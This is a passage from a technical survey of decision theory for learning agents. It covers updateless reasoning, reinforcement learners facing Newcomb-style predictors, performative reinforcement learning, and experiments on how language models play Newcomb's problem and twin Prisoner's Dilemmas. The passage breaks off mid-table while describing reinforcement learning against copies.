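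Suppose Alice commits to driving straight before considering that a predictor might be crazy. When she sees the predictor drive straight, she thinks of the possibility. An open-minded agent then asks what prior it should have had from the start and switches to the policy that this prior favors. If Alice decides that c should have been above 0.1, she swerves. An ordinary predictor can exploit this by driving straight, so she loses 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always be both immune to such exploitation and optimal according to its improved prior, and they prefer optimality.

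Demski defended a similar view in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward agents for acting on everything they have learned. An updateless agent may then behave as the lizards wish even on Earth, and no amount of evidence that it is on Earth will change its policy. Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent chooses its policy with beliefs that lag behind its latest information but eventually take in every fact. Policy selection with a growing f has the same structure. Such an agent eventually stops making sacrifices for the lizards, but it also ends up taking into account facts that it would have done better to ignore.

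Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, look for a rule that depends on the predictor. They note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and they call the updateless theory that Demski and Soto built from logical induction in 2023 "not a very good one". Their example is a variant of counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. The coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses.

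If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and adopt a policy of paying whenever the chance of heads is below 10/11, where the expected gain and loss are equal. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should disregard them, treat the coin as fair and pay. The agent should act on information exactly when the predictor takes it into account. By this standard, no single f can suit every predictor.

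Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to build an agent that follows this rule about the results of its own calculations. Practice tosses are separate observations, but an inductor gradually changes all its beliefs as it runs. A policy must therefore respond to the inductor's complete list of beliefs, and a sentence stating that list is much longer than any the inductor has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that gives such sentences coherent probabilities. The agent would also need sound estimates of what follows from each possible response to a list of beliefs, and the three authors offer only conjectures about how to obtain these estimates.

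## 2021: reinforcement learners that face a predictor of their policy

A reinforcement learner tries acts, records the rewards and gradually comes to favor the acts that brought the highest rewards. Like most learning agents, it does not reason about its own future acts. Bell and colleagues asked what happens to standard reinforcement learners when people or other programs know their policy and respond to it.

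Their opening example is a self-driving car. Suppose a company tests a car that randomly drives either carefully or more aggressively each day. Other drivers don't know which to expect, so they treat the car the same way every day. Careful driving will probably do better in the test, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once many careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, and start cutting them off and refusing to give way. Journeys become much longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The test could not reveal these effects, and neither could other experiments in which drivers can't predict the car's behavior. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers already bully timid autonomous cars.

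### Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of acts, a rule for the probability of each next state, a rule for the reward, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and act. In a Newcomblike decision process, they may also depend on the agent's policy π. Both rules must specify the result of each act under every policy, even a policy that never takes that act.

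Economists would often model this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and followers choose their best replies. A Newcomblike process is more general because the environment can respond to the policy in any way. Bell and colleagues think this generality suits human drivers, who may reason badly about rare crashes and have only a simplified idea of how the car behaves.

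Most of their results assume that the process is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly. They find this plausible even when the environment has the agent's source code. Extracting exact probabilities from the code may be infeasible, but a predictor can estimate them by running the code several times, and a response based on such samples varies continuously with the policy.

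Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state, $5 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The predictor is a noiseless policy-reader, so a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns on average

p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

This rises from $5 for a constant two-boxer to $10 for a constant one-boxer, although two-boxing pays $5 more at every fixed p.

### What a value-based learner does

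The learners in question are value-based: for each state and act they keep an estimate, the Q-value, of the discounted reward that will follow. In a problem with one state and γ = 0, the learner updates the Q-value of the act it has just taken by

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × reward,

where α is the learning rate. If α is 1 divided by the number of times the learner has taken the act, Q is simply the average reward so far. With more than one state, the update also includes an estimate of what the next state is worth. The common methods (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA) differ only in how they calculate that estimate.

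The learner also needs a rule for turning Q-values into choices. An ε-greedy learner with two acts takes the one with the higher Q-value with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. A softmax learner takes each act with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is the temperature. It chooses almost evenly when the temperature is high and nearly always takes the act with the highest Q-value when it is low. Bell and colleagues usually let ε or β shrink toward zero over time.

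An example learner is ε-greedy with ε fixed at 0.02, and it changes its policy only between long blocks. It averages each act's rewards over a block and prefers the act with the higher average in the next. It starts out preferring to one-box.

| Block | Preferred act | One-boxing averages | Two-boxing averages | All rounds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One-boxing | $9.80 | $14.80 | $9.90 |
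| Second | Two-boxing | $0.20 | $5.20 | $5.10 |
| Third and later | Two-boxing | $0.20 | $5.20 | $5.10 |

In every block, the learner's figures are correct and favor two-boxing by $5. It therefore switches to two-boxing after the first block, loses almost half its income and never switches back.

The same learner does well against a fixed-accuracy predictor, because this is the kind of ordinary decision process its methods were designed for. One-boxing is then worth 10R and two-boxing 5 + 10(1 − R), whatever the learner usually does, so one-boxing is worth more when R is above 0.75. At R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $9 and two-boxing $6. A learner that starts out one-boxing continues, and one that starts out two-boxing switches after the first block. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), applied unmodified reinforcement learning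 to Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and reports that the learners arrive at the solution with the highest expected utility. It also argues that a Newcomb-like model suits dealings between people and machines better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does.

How often the learner updates its policy strongly affects its results against the policy-reader. Suppose that it updates after every round instead of every block, using the average of all past rewards, and that the predictor always reads its current policy. After a long run of one-boxing, its estimate for one-boxing is about $9.80. Its first experiment with two-boxing most likely earns $15, so it switches to two-boxing. The predictor detects the switch at once and almost certainly leaves the box empty. After two more rounds at $5 each, the average for two-boxing has fallen to $8.33, and the learner returns to one-boxing, for which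 its estimate has hardly changed. From then on, an experiment that earns $15 leads to only about one further round of two-boxing. In the long run, this learner two-boxes in about 4% of rounds and still earns about $9.80 a round.

The escape depends on abrupt changes of policy. A softmax learner whose temperature falls slowly passes through policies that mix the two acts. It often samples one-boxing while the forecast is getting worse, so its estimate for one-boxing falls too and it ends up two-boxing. The escape also depends on the ε-greedy learner's starting policy. If it had begun by two-boxing, it would nearly always have found an empty box when it tried one-boxing.

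### Where learning can end

The central theorem of Bell and colleagues applies to any learner that meets two conditions. The learner must be greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of its taking an act whose Q-value is clearly below the best shrinks to zero. Its Q-values must also be accurate in the limit, meaning that if the policy approaches some final policy, the Q-values approach the true values under that policy. If such a learner's policy converges, the final policy is ratifiable in every state that the learner keeps visiting, which means that each act the learner takes there under the final policy is best, given that it follows that policy.

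The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the final policy sometimes took act a even though act b was worth more under that policy. The Q-values would eventually reflect the difference, and the learner would stop taking a, so a could not have been part of the final policy.

Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the accuracy condition in every continuous process if the learner stores a separate Q-value for each state and act, tries every act infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. The theorem covers learners that approximate their Q-values with a neural network only if the approximation converges to the true values. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box, so no learner it covers can converge to one-boxing. The theorem does not guarantee that a learner will converge, and the ε-greedy learner that updates every round switches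 back and forth forever.

Without exploration, the restriction is much weaker. If the learner's Q-values need to be accurate only for the acts it keeps taking, all the acts its final policy uses must have equal value, but an act it never takes may be better. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, including always one-boxing. A learner that has stopped experimenting may therefore keep one-boxing, as an agent with a logical inductor may.

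Even this weaker test can rule out the best policy. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, act A's payoff is always 1 higher than act B's, but both payoffs are reduced by 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of A. The best policy takes A with probability 0.505 and averages about 0.50. It is not a possible end point because it sometimes takes B even though A is better. The only ratifiable policy is always to take A, which averages −24.

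A problem can also have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose the agent plays a coordination game against an opponent who draws from the agent's own policy. The agent gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, though the last averages only 2/3. The ratifiable policies here are exactly the strategies that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. Bell and colleagues note a parallel with fictitious play, an old model of learning in games, which can converge only to Nash equilibria and sometimes does not converge.

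### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every continuous Newcomblike process has at least one ratifiable policy. They map each policy to the set of policies that would be best if the environment stayed as that policy made it. The theorem guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set, but a learner may have no way of reaching it.

In Death in Damascus, let survival be worth 10 and death nothing, and let Death go to each city with the probability that the agent's policy assigns to it. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, which is also the best one and averages 5. An ε-greedy learner with a small ε cannot follow it, because it always gives one city a much higher probability than the other. With ε = 0.02, it averages 20 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.39, whichever city it prefers. It soon learns that the other city is safer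 and switches its preference, and Death then goes there too. If the Q-values are simple averages, the learner spends half its time in each city over many rounds, as it would if it flipped a fair coin. This doesn't help, because Death responds to the learner's current policy, not its long-run record.

A softmax learner can randomize between actions, and Bell and colleagues tested whether it learns to. They used an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which earns about 6.67 on average. The temperature on round n was n raised to the power −a, so it fell faster when a was larger. They counted a run as a success if the Q-value for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds, because a learner stuck in Aleppo would earn only 5. They ran 20,000 simulations for most values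 of a, and 510,000 for each of a finer set between 0.5 and 0.55. The learner converged reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough.

The success rate shows a kink at a = 0.5, which Bell and colleagues say is not an artifact. To choose one city twice as often as the other at temperature β, the learner needs Q-values that differ by about 0.69β, so its estimates must become more precise as the temperature falls. The random error in an average of n rewards is proportional to n^−0.5. The kink plausibly occurs because the temperature falls faster than this error when a exceeds 0.5.

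Even a softmax learner that cools slowly can fail to converge, as Bell and colleagues show with the three-act Repellor Problem. If any act has a probability below 1/4, each act's expected reward is the probability of the next act, with the first act following the third. If all three probabilities are at least 1/4, each act gets an additional reward that grows with its own probability. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, where each act has an expected reward of about 2.03. But if the learner takes one act slightly more than a third of the time, that act becomes the best, so the learner takes it still more often and moves further from the even mixture. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely never converges if the learner explores forever, uses the same learning rate for all acts and becomes ever more sensitive to small differences between Q-values, as a cooling softmax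 learner does.

Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the same happens in a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock draws every time and averages 0, the best possible result. But paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock, so constant rock is not ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is the even mixture, which averages −3, the lowest of any policy. In five simulated runs with a softmax learner, the probability of rock did not settle. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner and ε = 0.01, the learner switched from one move to another, and each cycle took longer than the last.

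Even if a policy never converges, the share of rounds in which the agent takes each act may converge. For problems with one state and learners that come to choose almost deterministically, Bell and colleagues prove that two acts can both keep a positive share in the long run only if always taking one is as good as always taking the other. In Death in Damascus this allows an even split, since Death always finds an agent that stays in one city. In Newcomb's problem, constant one-boxing earns $10 and constant two-boxing earns $5, so an ε-greedy learner cannot settle into a fixed mix of the two as ε goes to zero. If the shares converge, the learner must take one act in nearly every round, and the theorems allow that act to be one-boxing. This can happen with an ε-greedy learner that updates every round, because deliberate two-boxing quickly lowers the Q-value of two-boxing.

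### Stable policies and good policies

A company that periodically retrains its system on fresh data works much like the learner with long blocks. In supervised learning, researchers call this performative prediction, because the predictions help produce the data the company later trains on. Debmalya Mandal and colleagues extended the idea in *Performative reinforcement learning* (2023), where the policy changes both the rewards and the transitions. In *Performative Policy Gradient* (2025), Basu, Das and colleagues credit Bell and colleagues with first proposing such a setting.

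This literature distinguishes performative stability from performative optimality. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it induces, so stability is the counterpart of ratifiability. A policy is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more when each is evaluated in the environment it induces. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is stable and one-boxing is performatively optimal. Until 2025, most work on performative reinforcement learning aimed at stability. Mandal and colleagues showed that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds weakly enough to changes in the policy and the objective includes a suitable regularizer, a term that keeps the optimum from shifting abruptly when the environment changes slightly.

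Without such conditions, retraining can cycle forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than ½, and 1 otherwise. A model retrained on the latest data alternates between predicting 0 and 1. The example is like Death in Damascus, except that the response is discontinuous, so no stable model exists. Such jumps occur in practice. Schools may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin that the actual chance jumps at the cutoff. Even when a stable model must exist, finding one may be infeasible. Anagnostides and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that the task can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game,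 for which there is probably no efficient method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by choosing at random among many models. Their result applies to any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds is at most negligibly worse than that of the best single model on the same data. Drawing one of the learner's past models at random for each use produces a mixture that is stable no matter how the population reacts.

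In Newcomb's problem, this guarantee leads to low earnings. Whatever the predictor did in a given round, two-boxing would have earned $5 more than one-boxing, so every round of one-boxing adds $5 of regret. A no-regret learner must therefore two-box in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The ε-greedy learner that kept earning about $9.80 has a regret of about $4.80 a round, which is very poor by the standard measure, but it earns almost twice as much as a no-regret learner.

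In problems with several states, a different policy would visit different states. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is locally stable if no other policy looks better when its advantages are weighted by how often the current policies visit each state. It is globally stable if no other policy would earn more in the environments that the current policies induce, counting the states that the other policy would itself reach. Mandal gives an algorithm that approaches local stability however the environment reacts, even discontinuously. But one of the paper's examples, a chain of states that ends in either a good or a bad permanent state, has a locally stable mixture and no mixture that is close to globally stable. With a single state, the two kinds of stability coincide, and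 in Newcomb's problem both require always two-boxing.

### Learning the value of a policy

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, showed that a learner that repeats whatever has worked well ends up following evidential decision theory. Bell and colleagues explain that their learners behave differently because they choose a policy but assign values to acts. In Oesterheld's work and similar studies, the learner assigns values directly to the things it chooses between, which may be whole policies. Bell and colleagues mention learning to predict the payoff as a function of the policy as a possible remedy, but leave open how practical it would be.

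Basu and colleagues take a related approach with policy gradients, a method that adjusts the policy in small steps in whichever direction raises the payoff. Let q be the forecast probability of one-boxing, so that the learner's average payoff in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem is

5(1 − p) + 10q.

An ordinary policy gradient treats q as fixed. Raising p then lowers the payoff at a rate of 5, so the learner moves toward two-boxing from every starting point. But the predictor sets q equal to p, which adds 10 to the gradient. The full gradient is therefore +5, and following it leads to one-boxing. Basu and colleagues' algorithm accounts for this dependence with two extra terms, for how the rewards and the transitions change with the policy.

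Basu and colleagues compared their algorithm with two methods that aim for stability, in a simulated grid world with 20 random seeds and 1,000 iterations. Their algorithm reached an average value of about 18. The more stable of the other two methods hardly changed its policy between iterations, and its value stayed near 0. They prove that their algorithm comes within a certain distance of the optimum, but the proof requires the environment to respond smoothly, and the distance need not be small. The learner also needs some estimate of how the environment responds, which ordinary experiments with single acts do not provide.

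The algorithm in Chen and Huang's *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not need that estimate. It makes small changes to the policy in opposite directions, measures what each version earns in the environment it induces, and moves toward the better one. In Newcomb's problem it might compare p = 0.52, which earns $7.60, with p = 0.48, which earns $7.40, and would then raise p. Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm reaches the optimum in a reasonable number of steps if the learner visits every state often enough, the environment responds smoothly, and a bonus for randomizing outweighs the environment's sensitivity to the policy.

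Comparing policies is slower than comparing acts. With payoffs that vary between $0 and $15, it takes about 6,000 rounds of each policy before a difference of $0.20 is twice its standard error. The predictor also needs time to notice each change. The car company would have to run a careful fleet in one city and a more aggressive one in another until local drivers learned what to expect, because varying its driving style from day to day would not give them time to adjust. Larger differences take fewer rounds to detect. Against a noiseless policy-reader, one round each of constant one-boxing and constant two-boxing would reveal the full $5 difference. The agent of Aryal and colleagues also compares whole policies, but it needs no trials because it already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

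## 2023 to 2026: learners of similar ability that predict each other

Learners that compare acts tend toward two-boxing against a predictor that reads their policy, while learners that compare policies may need long trials of each policy. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) proposed the boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA), which instead compares hypotheses about how to act and trusts those that yield the predicted rewards. A BRIA does not have to randomize, unlike LIEDT, the evidential agent built on a logical inductor.

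In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. (Dividing the dollar amounts in the running example by 11 puts them in this range.) The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given.

### Promises and tests

A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent also states an estimate of the reward it will get, and must satisfy two rules.

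One rule forbids overestimation, meaning that in the long run the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward. This rule is easy to satisfy on its own, since an agent could estimate zero every time.

The other rule is a duty to test. An agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also test it infinitely often by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over all its tests, of

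reward received − reward promised.

This record must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. The agent therefore can't keep its estimates low to avoid a reliable hypothesis or raise them above what it earns.

The promises correct for unfair tests. Suppose the agent may pick any number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One policy always picks the largest number, and another often picks a smaller one. If the agent tests the first policy only on lists of small numbers, that policy could have the lower average reward, and a learner that repeats whatever has worked well would then prefer the worse policy. A BRIA compares each reward with what the hypothesis promised for that list, so a reward of 0.3 doesn't count against a hypothesis that promised 0.3.

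Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the rules with the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option a₀ pays 0.5. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its own program would know its choice in advance, and so could not choose the better option. If it knew it would choose a₀, then a₁ would be worth 1 and would be the better option. If it knew it would choose a₁, then a₁ would be worth nothing and a₀ would be better.

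A BRIA avoids this difficulty. The hypothesis "take a₀ for a reward of 0.5" always delivers what it promises, so its record never falls and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.5. Because the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 0.5. Option a₁ gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take a₀ in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The hypothesis "take a₁ for a reward of 1" still promises more, but its record falls by 1 in every test.

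### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build a BRIA by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

A hypothesis loses its wealth if the rewards it promised keep falling short, and it can then no longer win the auction. So that it can be tested again, the auction also pays every hypothesis an allowance. In round n, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis then receives an unlimited amount over time, although the total paid out per round shrinks to zero. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, so its average overestimation per round also shrinks to zero.

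Suppose the only hypotheses are the two about the Simplified Adversarial Offer, and the false one is number 1. Its allowance over the first million rounds is about 14.4. It has to pay about 0.5 or more to win each auction and gets nothing back, so it can win fewer than 30 auctions in those rounds.

The agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses it tests, though the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes. Without the extra power, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, always recommend a different option, and promise the maximum reward. The agent would reject that hypothesis forever without testing it, which the rules forbid.

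A BRIA can have high regret, the quantity that no-regret learners keep small. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, it earns a reward of 0.5, while choosing a₁ would have given it a reward of 1. Oesterheld and colleagues defend allowing high regret with their own version of Newcomb's problem, in which always two-boxing has the lowest regret of any policy but also the lowest reward.

### When one-boxing keeps its promise

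Oesterheld and colleagues derive from their Theorem 3 that BRIAs learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that in every round some option gives a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, where L may vary from round to round. If the hypotheses can identify that option and compute L, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly L.

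The premise is that one-boxing secures the reward in the same round. A predictor that foresees every act, including the tests, satisfies this premise. One-boxing then pays $10 each time, so the agent must average at least $10 per round. Two-boxing pays only $1, so the agent one-boxes in nearly every round.

A fixed-accuracy predictor with R = 0.9 does not meet that condition, because one-boxing sometimes pays nothing. But if the errors are random, another of the paper's theorems guarantees the agent at least the average payoff of an option whose rewards are independent random draws with known means. The agent therefore averages at least $9. Two-boxing averages $2, so the agent again comes to one-box.

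Theorem 3 of Oesterheld and colleagues implies an answer for one kind of predictor that cannot foresee the tests, though they do not discuss such predictors. Suppose the predictor puts 10P dollars in the opaque box, where P is its forecast probability of one-boxing, and the hypotheses have enough computing power to work out P. Two-boxing then always pays 10P + 1 dollars. By the theorem, the agent's average reward must be at least the average of 10P + 1. One-boxing pays only 10P, so the share of rounds in which the agent one-boxes must shrink toward zero. If the predictor learns this, P falls toward zero and the agent ends up with about $1 a round.

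The same theorem thus supports one-boxing against one predictor and two-boxing against another that may have only slightly less computing power. The first can run the agent's auction and so predict every test, while the second is limited to the computing power of the hypotheses and cannot always predict the agent correctly.

Even if the hypotheses cannot compute the predictor's forecast, the forecast may miss the agent's tests of them. Suppose the agent has settled on one-boxing and earns about $10. If a hypothesis recommends two-boxing and promises $10.50, more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to test it. If the predictor doesn't foresee the tests, each one pays $11 and the hypothesis's record improves. The agent is then no longer allowed to reject the hypothesis, so it cannot remain a one-boxer. Two-boxing averages less than $10 in the tests only if the predictor leaves the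 box empty in more than a tenth of them. LIEDT also starts to one-box when the predictor foresees a tenth of its acts.

### A predictor that is paid for being right

So far the predictor has followed a fixed rule, but two BRIAs can also play a game against each other, each learning from its own rewards. For this case, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which describes the possible long-run outcomes. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can secure with a single fixed act, whatever the other player does. For any two sets of hypotheses and any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are BRIAs whose long-run play comes as close to that mixture as one likes. Conversely, if the hypotheses include the simple constant ones, each player earns at least its maximin payoff in the long run.

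In the running example, let the predictor choose between filling the opaque box and leaving it empty, and let it earn 1 point whenever its choice matches the agent's act. The agent can secure $1 by two-boxing. The predictor can secure nothing, since either forecast could be wrong. Both of the following mixtures satisfy the theorem:

| Long-run play | Agent averages | Predictor averages |
|---|---|---|
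| One-boxing with a full box in every round | $10.00 | 1 point |
| Two-boxing with an empty box in 95% of rounds, one-boxing with a full box in 5% | $1.45 | 1 point |

The theorem rules out the outcome in which the agent always two-boxes and the box is always empty, because the agent then gets exactly its maximin payoff of $1. It allows mixtures arbitrarily close to that outcome. Standard game theory predicts only the excluded outcome, since two-boxing dominates and the predictor's best reply is to leave the box empty. Oesterheld and colleagues emphasize that their result differs from the folk theorems for repeated games, in which players cooperate for the sake of future rewards, because a BRIA aims only at the reward in the current round.

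The proof shows how an agent can keep one-boxing even though it must test its hypotheses. For example, in 97% of rounds the agent one-boxes and finds the box full. In another 2% it tests its hypotheses, and the predictor leaves the box empty. In the remaining 1% the predictor tests its own hypotheses, and the agent acts to make the forecast wrong. The agent always estimates that it will earn $5, which is less than it earns on average. If a hypothesis predicts $10.50 for two-boxing, the agent earns only $1 when testing it, so the hypothesis's record falls and the agent may reject it.

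This works because the players coordinate their tests. The predictor knows when the agent is testing and empties the box. A predictor of equal power could not do this if the tests were unpredictable. The tests are also unfair. In the mostly two-boxing case, the agent tests the hypothesis "one-box, which pays $9" only when the box is empty, so it rejects this hypothesis, even though one-boxing pays $10 in the 5% of rounds the players set aside for it. Promises correct for differences between rounds that a hypothesis can detect, but not for a predictor that reacts to the test itself.

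The theorem doesn't require the predictor to be accurate. Suppose the box is always full, and the agent two-boxes in 90% of rounds and one-boxes in the rest. The predictor is right in only 10% of rounds, but the agent averages $10.90, which is more than its maximin payoff of zero. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether any natural way of learning would lead to one outcome rather than another.

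### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies embedded Bayesian agents, which predict their own actions and have beliefs about whole universes that contain both their environment and their policy. An ordinary Bayesian learner has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. If an embedded agent's prior makes universes with similar agents likely, its own choice is evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Two identical copies can therefore cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as EDT recommends when the other player's move is likely to match.

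For such agents to predict one another correctly, each one's prior must give some probability to the truth, a condition called a grain of truth. This is hard because each agent is part of what the other must predict. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses may change the second agent's best policy. The first agent then needs a new hypothesis, which may change its own policy, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable prior exists for a class of universes that includes all the computable ones.

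They also prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately best given its own beliefs about how its acts are connected to the other agents' acts. Those beliefs can be wrong about acts the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always cooperates may believe that its copy would defect if the agent itself defected, and nothing in its experience would contradict this. LIEDT loses such beliefs because it explores.

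### Language models told how similar they are

Two copies of a language model are natural examples of equal-power predictors, since each can model the other about as well as it models itself. Researchers first studied how such models answer Newcomb's problem. In 2024 Oesterheld and four co-authors released a set of Newcomb-like questions for language models. Some test whether a model understands decision theory, and others test which answer it favors. An early 2026 forum post, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, summarizes their main finding that models that reasoned better about decision theory, and more capable models in general, were more likely to one-box.

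The post also reports an informal check of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2. All seven one-boxed when the large prize was $1,000,000, but DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing when it was reduced to $1,001. With that prize and a small prize of $1,000, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate. DeepSeek and Grok both assumed lower accuracy and calculated expected payoffs of about $990 for one-boxing and $1,010 for two-boxing. Grok still one-boxed, so a model's answer doesn't always follow from its own calculation.

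In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how models act when told that their counterpart is an imperfect copy. Nine models played a single Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player got 0. The researchers told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, where similarity meant how alike the two are in how they reason and reach conclusions about the same problem. They also told it that the other agent had the same information and that each was trying to maximize its own points. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and took ten samples at each setting.

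Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When similarity was mentioned, six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

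In their written reasoning, the models often calculated expected values. They took the similarity s as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperation is then worth 2s and defection 1, so cooperation is better when s is above 50%. Kundu and colleagues build an equilibrium concept on this idea. Players who all follow the same strategy are in equilibrium if none would gain by switching, given that each of the others would make the same switch with probability s. At s = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at s = 1 the players follow the strategy that is best for everyone to share.

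One variant of the experiment used the payoffs of the running example, in points instead of dollars, so mutual cooperation earned 10 points and mutual defection 1. This lowers the threshold to 10%. A counterpart that copies the agent's act 10% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin matches it 55% of the time, the accuracy at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing in the running example. In this variant and in one with a threshold of 20%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost every time at a similarity somewhere between 10% and 30%.

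These calculations assume that the counterpart's forecast depends on the agent's act, as a fixed-accuracy predictor's does, but the prompt doesn't specify this. Two agents can reason very similarly and still sample their final acts independently, as two runs of the same model do. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at most 70% of the time. Two independent runs with the prompt that produced this rate would choose the same act only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and given the 70% figure, one run's act would provide no further information about the other's.

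In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the supposed correlation between players' choices mattered more than identity. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves.

Models are also poor judges of whether a similarity score means anything. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from one of ten tests, such as the 2024 Newcomb-like questions, a personality test or a random series of coin tosses. The choice of test made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score was based only on random numbers. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

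When the models played each other using real similarity scores, their average payoff depended heavily on which test the scores came from. Scores based on agreement about moral dilemmas led to an average of 1.73 points, not far below the 2 points for full cooperation. Scores from the Newcomb-like questions led to 1.43, and those from a very hard knowledge exam, on which the models often disagreed, led to 1.02. When the models instead judged their similarity from each other's answers and reasoning on that exam, they rated themselves much more alike and averaged 1.62, although their actual tendency to make the same choice in the game had not changed.

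### Training against copies

In the similarity experiments, the models answered from what they already knew, but their behavior can change when they learn from the results of playing against copies. The August 2026 forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes such an experiment with Kimi K2.6, one of the models that had cooperated at high similarity. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its copy 2, so two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing.

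For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 responses and graded each one by its average score against the other 15. They then reinforced responses that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. For some mixtures of responses, the grades would be:

| Cooperators among the 16 | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
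| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

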